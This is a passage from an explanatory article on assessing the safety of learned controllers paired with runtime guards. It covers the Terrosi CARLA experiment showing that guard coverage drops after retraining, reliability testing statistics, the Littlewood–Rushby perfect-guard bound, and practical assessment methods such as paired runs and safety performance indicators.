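Without the guard, the fifth controller crashed 31% less often than the second, but with the guard it crashed 13% more often. An assessor who measured coverage with the second controller and assumed it would be the same with the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth, which is 39% too low. The contrast was greatest when the researchers doubled only the number of vehicles. Without the guard, the fifth controller then crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the guard it crashed 18% more often.

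A developer who tested only the controllers would release the fifth, even though the guarded car was safest with the second. But the guard reduced crashes for every controller, and the guarded car was safer with the fifth controller than with the first. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that training usually makes a guarded car more dangerous.

The drop in coverage is the most certain result, because it appeared at all four traffic levels and was large (from 76% to 57% in the lightest traffic). The rise in the crash rate is less certain. Each controller could crash at most 600 times at each level, and in the lightest traffic the difference between the second and fifth controllers was only 4%, which could easily be chance. All five controllers came from the same training process, so we can't tell from these results how often such reversals happen. Terrosi and colleagues suggest repeating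 the training to find out.

They also warn against applying their numbers to real cars. Their car was immature and still crashed about once every 6 kilometres, even with its best controllers and the guard. This gave them plenty of crashes to count, whereas a finished product would have very few. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that a safety argument can't assume it is rare.

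Another limitation is that the simulated guard could prevent crashes but not cause them. On a real road, braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. The guard raised false alarms in between 0.4% and 1% of safe frames. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.8% means a false alarm about every 12 seconds, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. The designers would have to make the guard less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage. Terrosi and colleagues add that a better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would trigger risky emergency braking by the guard.

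There is separate evidence that retraining introduces new mistakes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that classified sessions of computer communication as clean or as attacks. Retraining it on twice as much data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99% on 170,603 test sessions, but it now misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. An accuracy of 99% leaves about 1,700 errors, so nearly half of them were new.

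The researchers call these new errors "regression faults" and give the example of a car that measures distance with both a camera network and a laser. The network may be good at detecting a kind of obstacle that the laser misses. If it loses this ability in retraining, both will miss those obstacles, even though the network is better on average. The project did not test whether this happens.

### How much testing can establish

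An assessor could avoid the formula by testing the complete system and counting its failures. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act safely. The probability of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million, the assessor needs so many tests that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

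(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≈ 3 million. If one test fails, the assessor needs about 4.7 million tests in total to make the same claim, and if two fail, about 6.3 million. If the developers change the system in response to a failure, the earlier tests were run on a different version and may no longer count.

Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal car accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To claim a rate no higher than 10 per billion with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test for 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

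The tests must also resemble real use. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) requires testers to choose demands at random, with the same probabilities as in operation, and to have a correct way of judging each result. Under these conditions, Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. By the calculation above, supporting such a claim takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

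Even this is difficult for a guard, because each demand on it is a dangerous situation. If the robot's controller creates one every 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 would take 30 million hours. The assessor therefore has to simulate dangerous situations, in the same proportions as the controller would create them. Those proportions change when the developers retrain the controller.

Testing can establish more if engineers already have good reasons to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation in which engineers who have examined a system are 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about another 10n without failure. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing would therefore support a claim about 100,000 hours of use, which might cover a small fleet's first year. If that year passed without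 failures, it would support a claim about a second year with a larger fleet.

Philip Koopman has objected that the method exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical if the risk is acceptable at every stage. Besides initial confidence in the system, the method requires the system and its surroundings to stay much the same. A learned controller usually meets neither condition, because nobody can examine it closely enough to have that confidence and its developers keep updating it. A short, hand-written guard is a much better candidate.

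### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to account for confidence in a simple guard when calculating risk. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and it had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they were free of mistakes. The other system was hard-wired and did far less, and it was so simple that it might have contained no design mistakes.

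The same reasoning applies to a controller and its guard. Let p_A be the probability that the controller fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. An accident requires the controller to fail and the guard to be imperfect, because a perfect guard would prevent an accident whenever the controller failed.

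An imperfect guard might still work on most demands, but nobody knows how many. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the controller does. This assumption can only make the estimate too high. It gives

P(accident) ≤ P(controller fails and guard is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether the guard is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that the guard contains a mistake doesn't change the probability that the controller will fail on this particular demand. Multiplying the failure rates of two versions would be wrong, as Eckhardt and Lee's model showed, because when one fails, the demand is more likely to be difficult for the other too.

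Suppose the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect. The probability of an accident on a demand is then at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. The 1% means that if many teams built such a guard with equally careful methods, about one guard in 100 would contain a mistake. To support the figure for the controller with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Supporting one in 100,000 by testing the whole system would take about 300,000.

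The bound also makes it easier to reassess the system after retraining. A perfect guard has a coverage of 100% whatever mistakes the controller makes, so the assessor must measure p_A again but can keep p_B. This holds only while the new controller operates within the guard's assumptions. If it drives the robot faster than the guard's designers allowed for, the guard may not be able to stop the robot in time.

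The bound also needs accurate values for p_A and p_B, which an assessor can only estimate, and errors in the two estimates may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the company's engineers are equally likely to be excellent, which would make the values 0.0001 and 0.001, or mediocre, which would make them 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the earlier result.

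Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate term, C, for mistakes that would defeat both parts at once, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. The bound becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B

They suggest a value of about 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. In the example, this doubles the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing the probability that the guard is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Beyond that point, the assessor should put more effort into looking for shared mistakes. An obvious candidate in the factory robot is that its controller and guard might both rely on the braking figure for a dry floor.

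The calculation also leaves out hardware breakdowns, which need a separate estimate, and assumes that the guard can reach a safe state without the controller.

Engineers would normally support a small value of p_B with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby think that a value of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ is plausible for a small program. They worry more about mistakes in the specification than about errors in the software that checks the proof. Researchers who used software to analyse several specifications written in Z, a formal language, found flaws in most of them. The program that runs may also differ from the verified design, so the guard still needs thorough testing. If it fails even one of these final tests, the engineers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it.

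This bound rarely helps when the guard uses machine learning. If a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B, the probability that the guard is imperfect, is 1, and the bound is no better than the controller's own failure probability. The assessor can't use 0.001 as p_B, because that is the detector's failure rate. A guard without machine learning can also be imperfect. The one in the CARLA experiment failed to prevent at least a quarter of the crashes, so its p_B is also 1.

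Engineers can sometimes narrow the safety claim until a perfect guard is possible. A guard that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace is a good candidate, because it needs only a conventional navigation system. The bound then covers the risk that the drone leaves its airspace, but not the risk that it hits something inside it.

### What an assessor should do

Assessors can't claim that most guards around learned controllers are possibly perfect, so they have to measure how the controller and guard perform together. Engineers can start with fault injection, where they freeze a sensor, delay a command or corrupt a value and see whether the guard responds. This works well for finding mistakes in the guard but poorly for measuring coverage, because the injected faults may not resemble real ones.

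Popov and Strigini describe a case in which the measurement should be reliable. Engineers can test how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults then occur more often but in the same proportions, so the measured coverage should also apply in normal use, provided that the faults don't arrive faster than the computer can recover. There is no similar way to make design mistakes show up more often. Popov and Strigini also warn against using injected faults to rank products. A guard that catches 90% of injected faults may still catch more of a real controller's mistakes than one that catches 95%.

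To measure coverage, the assessor should use paired runs like those in the CARLA experiment, with the controller that the company plans to release. The assessor records the dangerous situations the controller creates without the guard, replays them with the guard, and sorts the results by type, because high overall coverage can hide a weakness. The factory robot's coverage was 94.1% overall but only 50% for overhanging obstacles.

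Paired runs need a simulator that gives the same result when nothing has changed. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator that could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute. Its timing also varied from test to test, so the tests were not repeatable. If a crash occurred without the guard but not with it, the simulator rather than the guard might have made the difference. The assessor should run some scenarios twice with nothing changed before trusting any comparison.

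Physical tests are also necessary. The golf cart's team put it on rollers in a laboratory and found several problems that had not appeared in the simulator. For example, the object detector often mistook a panel with a picture of a car for a bed. The cart's safety monitor used a laser to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. According to the recorded laser data, the monitor should have stopped the cart much earlier than it did. The team had not yet found the cause.

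A fault like this can stay hidden for a long time, because a broken guard behaves the same as a working one until it has to intervene. Suppose the factory robot's guard breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 200 hours. When they find a breakdown, the guard has been down for 100 hours on average, so it is out of action about 1% of the time. Its coverage can't exceed 99%, however good its rules are. Daily tests would reduce the downtime to 0.12%. The technicians should place a real object in front of the laser and measure how soon the brakes act, because testing only the computer would miss a dirty lens or a worn brake.

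The assessor also has to count the harm that the guard causes. Littlewood and Rushby add the risk from needless interventions to the risk from missed ones. Suppose a robot gets into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the guard's coverage is 99.9%, which leaves one accident per million hours. The guard also stops the robot needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 injures someone, perhaps because a vehicle runs into the robot from behind. That adds one injury per million hours. If the designers raise coverage to 99.99% but double the needless stops, accidents from missed interventions fall from 1 to 0.1 per million hours, but injuries from needless stops rise from 1 to 2, so the total rises from 2 to 2.1.

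A small detail made the golf cart's false alarms worse. After a single brake signal, even a mistaken one, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The team proposed a persistence filter, so an assessor would have to check that the cart still stopped in time for a real obstacle with the filter in place.

After release, accidents should be too rare to give much information, so the operator needs other measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track less critical claims that support the main one. If the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, a supporting claim might be that it keeps a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer than this, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or the safety case.

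Useful indicators for a guard are the number of interventions and the distance left when the vehicle stops. Suppose that after an update, interventions by a fleet's guards fall from 40 a month to 10, but the number in which the vehicle stops within 10 centimetres of the obstacle rises from two to four. Although there are fewer interventions, the share that are close calls has risen from 5% to 40%, which suggests that the remaining situations are harder for the guard. One month's figures are too few to prove this, but they are a good reason to repeat the paired runs.

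The operator shouldn't wait for such a sign after retraining. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to a learned component requires a new quantitative assessment of the whole system, which they admit is much more work than assessing the parts separately. The new controller may fail in scenarios that the old one handled well, so the assessor has to run all the scenarios again without the guard, record the new dangerous situations and replay those with the guard. The company should then use the accident rate for the whole system to decide whether to release the update. In the factory example, it should reject the retrained controller, because accidents would rise from 59 to 76 per million hours. It could keep the old controller while it trains the new one on overhanging obstacles or adds a sensor that helps the guard detect them.

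Developers could also train the controller on the guard's alerts, since each alert marks a situation the controller should have avoided. This would mostly teach the controller to avoid dangers the guard already detects. Terrosi and colleagues leave for future experiments the question of whether it would worsen the loss of coverage.
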